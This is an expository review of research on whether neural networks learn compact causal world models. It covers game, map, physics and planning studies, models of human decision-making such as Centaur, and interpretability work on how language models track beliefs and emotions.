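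Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a general condition for when a simple model describes what a network does. Let L be the network and H the simple model, such as the rules of Othello applied to a board. Let τ translate the network's activity into the simple model's variables, and let ω match each change i to the network with a change to the simple model. The condition is

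τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

for every change i under consideration. In other words, changing the network and then reading off the result should give the same answer as changing the board and applying the rules. This is the same kind of requirement that *Public Static* places on a summary that has to answer questions about actions.

The Othello network comes close to meeting this condition for changes to single squares, but it probably uses simpler rules alongside its model of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where they could read the whole board correctly. An empty square is more likely to be a legal move late in the game, so a shortcut may be good enough. Interventions on the network's representation of the board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors on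 average, so it seems to use the board there too.

### Whether knowledge comes in separable parts

Adding a direction for "mine" works on many boards only if the direction is much the same whatever else is on the board. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out when training produces such directions. If a network is shown red and blue squares and circles, subtracting its average activity for red circles from its average activity for red squares gives one direction, and doing the same for blue gives another. α, the cosine of the angle between them, is 1 if "square rather than circle" has the same direction in both colours and 0 if the two directions are unrelated.

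For a simple linear network with two concepts, they proved that α ends up at

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Here νₓ measures how much the inputs depend on the particular combination of shape and colour, relative to how much they depend on shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the answers the network has to give. If νₓ is 0.25 and ν_y is 0.04, α is 0.82. If either is zero, α is 1. In real networks, α can level off far below 1, as it did in one that the researchers trained on images. They also proved that the non-linear functions in a network's layers weaken the alignment, and found evidence of this in the language model Gemma 4.

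The alignment affects how well a probe works in a new setting. By their approximation, if a shape probe trained on red examples would be wrong on 2.3% of blue ones at α = 1, it would be wrong on about 5% at α = 0.82 and 16% at α = 0.5. If a model represented the engineer's annoyance about deadlines and about pay in quite different directions, a probe trained on the first would miss much of the second, and a planner would need a separate rule for each.

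Even if a network represents each concept in one consistent direction, its knowledge could still consist of thousands of narrow rules that don't form a compact model.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network's knowledge forms one consistent model. They trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, which in their data has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and some from random walks. In each case, the network's top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

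Legal predictions are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. The researchers illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that continues until the board is full. If each of the seven columns has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore devised a stricter test, called compression. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other, so the network should accept the same continuations after both. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50 out of 1, and the others scored 0.10 or less. The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes, and it contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Correct routes with random errors added at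 the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so random errors alone would not explain these faults.

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activity when the taxi was there to get a pattern. By comparing new activity with these patterns, they could identify the taxi's location at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They then edited the activity to represent the taxi at a different intersection, also one turn from the destination but in another direction. The network chose the correct turn for the new location in 93% of 200 tests, compared with 8% when they used the patterns of random intersections and 0% when they made no edit.

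The network also represented where each turn leads. The researchers inserted an intersection's pattern, fed in a turn and checked which other intersection's pattern grew most. For 76.6% of the streets tested, the pattern that grew most was that of the correct next intersection. A separate signal in the network's activity gave the direction of the destination, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When the researchers removed this signal, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

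The network's routes implied such a strange map because of how it stores intersections. It represents thousands of them mostly within 244 dimensions, so their patterns overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. If the signal for the true location gets weak, the pattern for another intersection can outweigh it and produce an illegal turn. This mostly happens when the taxi has already made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map.

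The same weakness affects the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes and found that the network had the correct shared location after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed. The failures arose in the continuations, because these took the taxi into unfamiliar situations. When they kept strengthening the signal for the correct location, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate with detours from 63% to 72%. The strength of this signal therefore explains only some of the failures, but the claim that this network had no coherent map now looks wrong.

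The networks trained on shortest routes are different. The table combines results from both studies. In the detour test, each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal turn.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Compression score | Valid routes with detours | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 31 million | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
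| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The amount of data is probably not the main reason the random-walk network had a better map. It had the most data, but the network trained on 31 million routes did about as badly as the one trained on 2.9 million. Random walks include turns that a sensible driver would avoid, and a planner needs those turns when the usual road is closed. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. A network trained on random games did well on their tests and one trained on championship games did badly, although there were also far fewer championship games.

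This is a problem for anyone who wants to plan with a model of the engineer, because people have a purpose when they write emails, much as taxi drivers do when they choose routes.

### Predicting planets without the law of gravity

Training a network only to predict does little to replace many local rules with one general model if the local rules already work. Suppose 99% of the turns in a set of taxi routes are on 500 familiar stretches of road. A network with a separate rule for each stretch could get all of those turns right, and a full map could then improve only the remaining 1% of its predictions. The map would be far more useful after a road closure, but training doesn't reward that if the data contains no closures.

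Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for this problem in physics. They trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the paths accurately even in new systems. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. A network that already used Newton's law of gravity should have needed only a few examples to get the rest right. But the forces it predicted did not follow any sensible law, and the law that fitted them best was different for different sets of solar systems. The researchers concluded that the network had learned a collection of special-purpose rules.

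They also developed a general version of this test. They give each true state of the world a random label, train the network briefly on a few labelled examples and see how it labels the rest. A network that organises its knowledge by state should give the same label to inputs that lead to the same state, and often different labels to inputs that lead to different states. In Othello, networks tended to treat different boards as alike if the boards allowed the same next moves.

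The taxi network shows that a network can have this tendency and still learn a detailed map. Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns, which limits the harm when the network confuses two of them. Early in training, the network sorted intersections by their legal turns, and it learned to tell individual intersections apart only later. Grouping states by their available moves is a crude state abstraction. It is enough to avoid illegal moves, but a planner also needs to know where each move leads.

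In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure with planets to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own unrelated starting representation. The network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. A linear probe could explain about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, but small-scale detail was badly distorted. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly work out a force that depends on distance. In a simpler problem with one coordinate, Liu and colleagues found that when they doubled the number of bins, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

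They changed the setup by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding noise to the training positions so that small errors would not build up, and limiting how many past positions it could use. When it could use many past positions, the network fitted an ellipse to the path and continued it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. When it could use only a few, it developed representations of the gravitational force.

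A short history is sufficient because of the form of Newton's law. If r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun and Δt is a short time, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²,

where G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Fitting an ellipse can give equally good predictions for an undisturbed planet. But if a rocket pushes the planet, the ellipse fitted to its old path is no longer any use, whereas the formula needs just one more term for the push. The second model is the one to plan with.

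This result suggests that ordinary networks can learn a compact causal model, but that accurate prediction alone doesn't ensure that they do. Liu and colleagues also knew that a planet's future depends only on its recent motion. Nobody has an equally good simplification for an engineer, whose behavior may still be affected by something that happened two years ago.

### Looking ahead in chess

An accurate causal model is useful for planning only if something uses it to consider future actions. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network alone chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network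 didn't, reasoning that these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

The network computes a separate list of numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers could use activation patching, which copies activity from one position into another. They made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn, that greatly affected the strong network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the strong network on both versions, copied the numbers for one square at one layer from the changed version into the original, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the correct move.

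Much of the important information was on the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply. Replacing the numbers for that square at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most important of the 61 squares with no special role reduced the log odds by only 0.55. A probe could also predict the square of that later move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

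Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, as a planner would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers alternative lines and uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although its look-ahead varied a great deal between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that the network's learned priors can override its look-ahead. A network may therefore be able to work out the consequences of a move without playing accordingly.

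### Planning in Sokoban

The most complete evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or search procedure.

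The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and the network sometimes dropped a blocked route and found another. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit from waiting at about the same time as the representations of future moves appeared.

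To test whether the agent followed these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction of the first step to the start of the long one. When added at the last layer, these directions made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way round in 80.6%. Random directions of the same size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

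Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the method from the weights of a similar network. The network has channels that each hold one value for every square of the grid. In some, a high value means "push the box right from here", and in others it means up, down or left. A small set of weights copies the value to the next square in the same direction, which extends the route by a step. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the route and erase it. When two routes compete for a box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

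The weights that extend a route represent what a push does, so they amount to part of a causal model. The model is compact because the network applies the same weights at every square, and quick to query because the network extends many routes at once. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network on 10-by-10 grids, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when they multiplied these weights by 1.4. Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that a capable agent contains a model in some form, and in this study the researchers could observe the agent using one.

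Intervening directly on the channels for the agent's own movements also controlled the agent better than using a probe did, producing the intended action 53% of the time compared with 21%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes also pick up activity that merely correlates with the plan.

The network's design helped in this case because its channels have the same layout as the grid, and a push affects only nearby squares. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

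### Planning in text

Language models can also plan ahead within a pass, at least over short stretches of text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's activity already included the word "rabbit" before it began the second line, which it then ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", even though this didn't rhyme.

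The model had therefore picked a target and chosen the earlier words to reach it. This is a much smaller achievement than solving a Sokoban level, and the evidence for it is less general. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the explanations in that study hold for particular prompts, whereas an explanation based on the weights applies to every input.

A single pass limits how much a network can plan, because it has a fixed number of layers and each can build only on the results of earlier ones. The chess network has 15 layers. The Sokoban network runs three layers three times before each move, which is why extra runs before moving help it. Taufeeque and colleagues report that showing such a network the opening position ten times before it moved raised its success rate by 4.7%.

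A language model can get extra steps by writing out its reasoning, because each word becomes part of the input to the next pass. It can write down an option, predict the result, reject the option and try another. Bush and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by trial and error, corrects itself in this way. In chess, Leela's separate search also adds steps by running the network repeatedly on different positions.

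If the manager's model writes out ten drafts and predicts the engineer's reply to each, it is planning in text. This doesn't require search inside the network, but each prediction still depends on what the network has learned about the engineer. Writing more lets the model compare more drafts, but it won't correct a mistake in what the network has learned about the effect of an apology. A model of the engineer may need many more rules than a model of a box in Sokoban, because a push moves a box one square wherever the box is, while the effect of an apology depends on who is apologising, what for and how often they have done it before.

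## How compactly human behaviour can be described

A network can't learn a compact model of the engineer if his behaviour has no short description. Psychologists and economists have looked for such descriptions in laboratory experiments, where they can compare a short theory with the best possible predictions from the same facts.

### How complete a short theory is

A theory's error doesn't show by itself how good the theory is, because some of the error may be impossible to remove. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, proposed a measure that takes this into account:

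completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best),

where E_naive is the error of a crude guess, E_theory is the error of the theory, and E_best is the lowest error that any rule could achieve with the same facts. A theory scores 0 if it does no better than the crude guess and 1 if it captures everything predictable.

In their main example, 179 students in Zurich considered 50 lotteries and stated the certain payment each was worth to them. The crude guess was the lottery's average payout, which had a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, had an error of 68.43. The researchers estimated the best possible error with a lookup table that predicts the average answer to each lottery, which had an error of 65.58. Prospect theory therefore achieved 35.38 of the table's 38.23 reduction in error,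 a completeness of about 92%. With only four adjustable numbers, it did almost as well as 50 separate averages. Most of the remaining error came from people giving different answers to the same lottery.

The researchers also applied the measure to behaviour in games and in a coin task. In the games, each player chose one of three actions without knowing the other's choice, and the theory assumed that people think only a few steps ahead about what the other will do. In the coin task, people tried to make up eight flips of a fair coin, and the theory predicted the eighth flip from the first seven.

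| Behaviour | Crude guess | Short theory | Best possible | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Games where one action is clearly best against a random opponent | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Games where no action is always worse than another | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Imitating coin flips | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

A short description can exist even when a published theory scores low. The lookup table for coin flips has 128 entries, one for each sequence of seven flips. A table that uses only the number of heads has eight entries, and it captured 59% of the predictable variation, far more than the published theory did.

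A high completeness score can also mislead, because a theory flexible enough to fit any data would get a perfect score. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which measures how badly a theory fits artificial data. *Theory as data compression* (2026) treats the two measures as complementary. Completeness also scores only a theory's best-fitting version, however many other versions the theory allows. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes scoring all of a theory's predictions, so that a theory loses points if many of its versions are far from the best one.

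None of these measures tests whether a theory is causal. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of predicting the effect of a sales tax from data in which only firms changed prices. Shoppers might react differently to a price rise imposed by the government, so a theory could be complete for the old data and still fail to predict the tax's effect.

### A readable theory of risky choice

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices between pairs of gambles for 9,831 different pairs. The largest previous collection had fewer than 300. They then trained a series of neural networks, each with fewer restrictions than the last. The more restricted networks had to value each gamble separately, using the formula

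V = Σ u(xᵢ) · π(pᵢ),

where xᵢ is a payoff, pᵢ is its probability, and u and π are curves that the network learns. In expected utility theory, π(p) is just p. In prospect theory, it can be any curve. The least restricted network could use all the information about both gambles in any way.

The researchers scored each model by how often it identified the gamble that most people preferred in new pairs. Expected utility scored 81.41%, prospect theory 82.33% and the unrestricted network 84.81%. The network did better because the value people place on a gamble depends on what the alternative is. But the network was hard to interpret, so the researchers looked for the kinds of problem where the simpler theories predicted less accurately than it did. These included pairs in which every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, and pairs that set likely losses against high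 uncertainty.

They used this to build a readable model with two curves for payoffs and two for probabilities, which it mixes in proportions that depend on both gambles. If one gamble is better in every outcome, the model instead uses a fixed probability that people choose it. This model scored 84.15%. It achieves 98% of the network's improvement over tossing a coin, but expected utility already achieves 90%. It achieves 81% of the network's improvement over expected utility. How complete a theory seems therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

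The model is also less compact than its four curves suggest, since two neural networks set the proportions. When Peterson and colleagues used as little data as earlier studies had, theories written by people predicted better than the flexible networks, but with more data the networks predicted better. The researchers suspect that psychological theories have been simple partly because data was scarce, and expect theories to become more complex. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. A deep network predicted choices better than the leading theories across more than 90,000 decisions from over 2,400 games.

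### Networks with a few units

Average choices may be simpler than the choices of any one person. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted a separate network to each subject's repeated choices between options whose rewards changed over time. After each choice, the network updates a few numbers, called units, and uses only these to predict the next choice. The number of units needed for the best predictions is an estimate of how many facts about the past the subject's behaviour depends on.

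Modelling the behaviour of monkeys, rats and mice took networks with one to four units. For people, networks with 5 to 20 units fit best in three tasks with 918 to 1,961 participants each. Even networks with two to four units beat every established psychological model that tracked the same number of quantities.

Small networks like these can be easy to read. If the network has one unit, the subject's state is a preference between two options, which we can write as log odds. In an invented example, a person's log odds of choosing the left option are 0.5, a 62% chance. If a reward on the left adds 0.8, the chance rises to 79%. Four curves, one for each combination of choice and reward, describe everything the network does. Someone deciding whether to give a reward could read its effect off the curve. The network is also close to a causal model, because the rewards in these experiments were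 random once the subject had chosen.

The networks track few quantities, but they take many numbers to describe. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, while a typical psychological model has 2 to 10 parameters. An individual's network also needed 500 to 3,000 choices before it beat the older models, and the human participants had made only 150 to 200 each. Ji-An and colleagues solved this by training a large network on everyone's choices and then training each small network to imitate the large one's predictions for one person. Each small network therefore summarises one person but relies on data from many others. A language model trained on millions of emails might be able to summarise the engineer in a similar way.

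### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt to predict human behaviour in general is Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) rewrote 160 psychological experiments as text, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B further to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far in the experiment.

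The researchers tested Centaur on participants who were not in its training data. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, equivalent to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64%. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (56%), and psychological models designed for the particular tasks scored 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat the task-specific models in all but one of the experiments where such a model was available.

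Centaur is not a compact description of people. Its extra training alone added about 100 million adjustable parameters, or ten for every choice in the data. But Binz and colleagues showed how it could help to find one. In one experiment, participants chose between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of differing reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 suggested that participants were picking the product with more positive ratings and using the most reliable expert to break ties. On the Akaike information criterion, which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, this rule scored 181.7, much worse than Centaur's 72.5.

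They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. There, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Counting ratings gives the four experts equal weights of 1, while trusting the best expert first gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The researchers replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average of the two. If trusting the best expert makes up 70% of the average, for example, approval from the two least reliable experts is worth 0.86 in total, and approval from the most reliable is worth 1. The new model can be stated in one sentence, and it scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

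### Objections to Centaur

Critics doubt that Centaur's predictions depend on understanding the tasks. People often repeat or alternate their choices, and *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage to such patterns. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still beat the psychological models in all four. With only the choices left, it still beat them in two. But it did better with the original text, so it was using some of the information there.

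The false instruction is a slightly odd test, since the participants never received it and a model that ignored it would predict their choices better. The objection is still serious for planning, because instructions are one of the things a planner can change. A model that predicts the engineer's next reply mainly from his last few replies may be accurate, but it can't help the manager choose what to write.

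Planning several steps ahead also requires a model to continue from its own predictions. Binz and colleagues let Centaur do this in three tasks, and its behaviour resembled people's. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a separate evaluation, also with three tasks, in which Centaur predicted accurately but generated behaviour that differed systematically from human data. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics had also pointed out that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and had superhuman reaction times.

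Pirolli (2025) objects in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. This objection matters a great deal for psychology but perhaps less for a planner, which could do without an account of cognition if the model correctly predicted the effects of actions.

### Automated search for short theories

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), three of whom helped create Centaur, answered the critics with an experiment. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, they argue that an imperfect simulator can still be good enough to find theories that apply to people. Their system starts with two theories, written as short programs. Language models design experiments in which the theories should give different results, Centaur takes the place of the participants, and the system rewrites whichever theory does worse. They ran this for 25 cycles on choices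 between products with up to five ratings of differing reliability.

The best theory the system found is short. In it, people check the ratings in order of reliability and stop if one difference is large compared with the others. If none is, they add up all the differences, giving more weight to the more reliable ratings. On ten experiments with real people, the theory predicted the share who would choose each product with a mean squared error of 0.021, or a typical error of about 14 percentage points. The two starting theories had errors of 0.110 and 0.161 (33 and 40 points). Theories the system had found using human participants had an error of 0.018, but it had derived them from those same ten experiments.

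Jagadish and colleagues drew each theory's parameters at random from the ranges the theory allows instead of fitting them to the human data, so a theory couldn't succeed just because one set of values worked well. They explain the success by saying that Centaur, as the simulator, only has to be right about the differences between rival theories. The result shows that Centaur can be useful for research despite its errors, at least in one run on one task. It doesn't show that Centaur understands instructions, and the researchers accept that its errors could produce theories of Centaur instead of people.

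### Dimensions of other people's minds

People also seem to use compact descriptions of each other. Diana Tamir, Mark Thornton and colleagues scanned the brains of people who were thinking about others' mental states. Three dimensions predicted the patterns of activity: whether the state is rational or emotional, how much it affects other people, and whether it is pleasant. In *People represent mental states in terms of rationality, social impact, and valence* (2020), Thornton and Tamir combined four such studies and found that the three dimensions explained over 80% of the reliable variance (the variance not due to measurement noise).

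These dimensions describe how people think about minds, which could differ from how minds work. However, in *Mental models accurately predict emotion transitions* (2017), Thornton and Tamir found that people's estimates of how likely one emotion is to follow another closely matched records of real emotions. The dimensions explained only part of this accuracy. Knowing that annoyance often gives way to calm also doesn't help us choose between two messages unless we know how each message affects the annoyance.

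### Individuals, conversations and unfamiliar situations

Behaviour in narrow laboratory tasks can be described compactly, but this is partly because the experimenters, as in the maze experiments, decided what the options were and which facts could matter.

There is some evidence that differences between people can also be described briefly. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their answers to five lotteries. This reduced the best possible error from about 66 to 55, and prospect theory with separate parameters for each group was 96% complete. Peterson and colleagues adjusted their readable model to individuals and got an average error of 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory. Both results are about gambling. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur's data comes mostly from Western, educated populations and neglects individual differences such as age and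 personality. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes giving simulators this kind of information, including scores on psychiatric questionnaires.

Conversations are a much harder case, and none of these studies tested one. In Jagadish and colleagues' task, each choice was independent of the one before, and participants got no feedback. They suggest this helped, because Centaur is known to differ from people when choices depend on earlier ones. In a conversation, almost every reply depends on earlier ones, and the participants can say anything.

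The evidence on unfamiliar situations is mixed. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) predicts that economic theories will transfer to new settings better than flexible algorithms do. But when Binz and colleagues moved from a task with two options to one with three, the psychological model scored 0.98 (lower is better), barely better than the 1.10 for random guessing, while Centaur scored 0.42. Centaur had been trained on other tasks with more than three options, so the new task was not entirely unfamiliar to it. The engineer may never have had a project cancelled before, and a short theory that fits his replies about routine work could fail to predict his reply to a cancellation, much as the psychological model failed on the new task.

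## Studies of how language models represent people

The engineer's reaction to the news will depend partly on what he already knows. If he still believes his project is safe, a message that treats the cancellation as common knowledge will probably annoy him. To predict this, a language model has to keep his beliefs separate from the facts in the manager's request. Researchers have used probes and interventions to look for this separation inside language models, as they did with games and maps.

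### What each character knows

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories in which a character can miss an event and so end up with a false belief. They trained linear probes on attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Probes on many heads could predict what was true in the story. Most did no better than a baseline at predicting what the character believed, but some could predict both. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models were Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and the separation between truth and belief also appeared in tasks the probes had not been trained on. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) describes similar results for LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes video as input.

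Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, note that changing these belief representations substantially changes a model's performance, but that this doesn't explain how the model works out the answer. They traced the process through simple stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does, and the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, the steps are roughly these:

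1. In layers 20 to 34, the model labels the characters and objects by order of appearance. Bob and the bottle are first, and Carla and the cup are second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activity at the word "beer" includes copies of the labels for Bob and the bottle, along with a label that marks beer as the first drink.
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so their labels also reach the last position in the text. They match the labels stored at "beer", and the model copies back the label "first drink".
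4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses this label to find the word "beer", which becomes its answer.

The researchers tested the last two steps by copying the model's activity at the last position from one story into another. In the first story, the correct answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. In the second, it was coffee, the second drink mentioned. When they did this between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. After layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 tests. The middle layers therefore contain the drink's place in the list, and only the later layers contain the drink itself.

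If a sentence in the story states that Bob can see what Carla does, he also knows what is in the cup. The model marks that sentence and looks back to it while processing the question. The researchers took the model's activity for that sentence and the question from a story where Bob could see Carla and copied it into one where he couldn't. The answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. They suspect that the model retrieves Carla's label in this step, but they can't confirm it because the stories have only two characters.

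Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B go through the same steps. When a story had three characters, all three models could still answer correctly if no character saw another, but none could do so consistently when the story specified who saw whom.

### False beliefs and false photographs

The restaurant stories mostly test whether a character knows something at all. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) is about false beliefs. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The question is where Alice would go to find it. In a second version, Alice sees Bob move the truck.

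The researchers copied the output of each of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's 1,920 attention heads from one version of a story into another and measured how the answer changed. Heads that respond to whether Alice's belief is out of date are mostly in layers 29 to 35, and heads that retrieve the answer are mostly in layers 36 to 46. In the false-belief version, the retrieval heads attend mainly to "Elm Avenue". When the researchers removed the out-of-date signal just before the last group of retrieval heads, those heads attended mainly to "Juniper Lane" instead. Adding the signal to the other version had the opposite effect.

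The same early heads were active in two tasks that have nothing to do with minds. In one, somebody photographs the truck before or after it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. In the other, a line of Python code either copies a list, so that the copy keeps its old values, or gives the same list a second name. The researchers measured how the activity of 22 heads differed between out-of-date and up-to-date cases in the belief stories and in each of these tasks. They then added each difference to the same heads while the model answered questions about beliefs. This shifted the log odds of the alternative answer by 20.9 when the difference came from the belief stories, 23.2 when it came from the photographs, and 15.6 when it came from the code. On the photograph and code questions, a difference taken from another task had only 23% to 68% of the effect of the task's own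 difference.

The model seems to answer the question about Alice with a general check for out-of-date information. In people, by contrast, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction usually responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. A person and a model can therefore agree on where Alice will go without having the same concept of belief. Sahin and colleagues caution that other parts of the model may be specific to beliefs, and that their stories followed only three templates.

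*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that theory of mind has its own separate part of the model. It identifies very sparse patterns of weights on which theory-of-mind performance depends. Disturbing these weights also damages models' ability to track word positions and understand language. This would make sense if models track beliefs with labels for order. But it also means that the small number of weights is weak evidence about how compact a model's knowledge of people is, because that knowledge can depend on a few weights without being contained in them.

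### Separating belief from fact

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used even shorter texts, such as one in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. They searched the model's activity for subspaces, or small sets of directions, that controlled the answer. They found that one subspace holds a colour and that others, at the end of the question, determine whether the model reports the colour Anna believes the cup to be or its true colour.

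The researchers tested the selecting subspaces by inserting activity from a text about a different object in a different colour. Activity from a text about a belief switched the answer from the cup's true colour to the one Anna believed, and activity from a text about a fact switched it from the believed colour to the true one. This happened in every test in Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, and the colour from the other text never appeared in the answer. Removing the relevant subspace from OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy from 96% to 0% on questions about beliefs and from 100% to 2% on questions about facts.

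The colour subspace has eight dimensions, while such a model computes several thousand numbers for each word. The subspace works much the same whether the text states Anna's belief or the model has to infer it from what she saw. In models not further trained as assistants, a subspace found with one kind of belief had 74% to 97% of its usual effect on the other.

*Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for this kind of research, reports attention heads that separate general knowledge, personal beliefs and beliefs attributed to others. The system found these heads in Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and again in OLMo. Disabling the heads confirmed their roles, and strengthening the right one for a given question is a way to correct the model.

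### Emotions, including the other person's

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of emotions, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in neutral text. This gave one direction per emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

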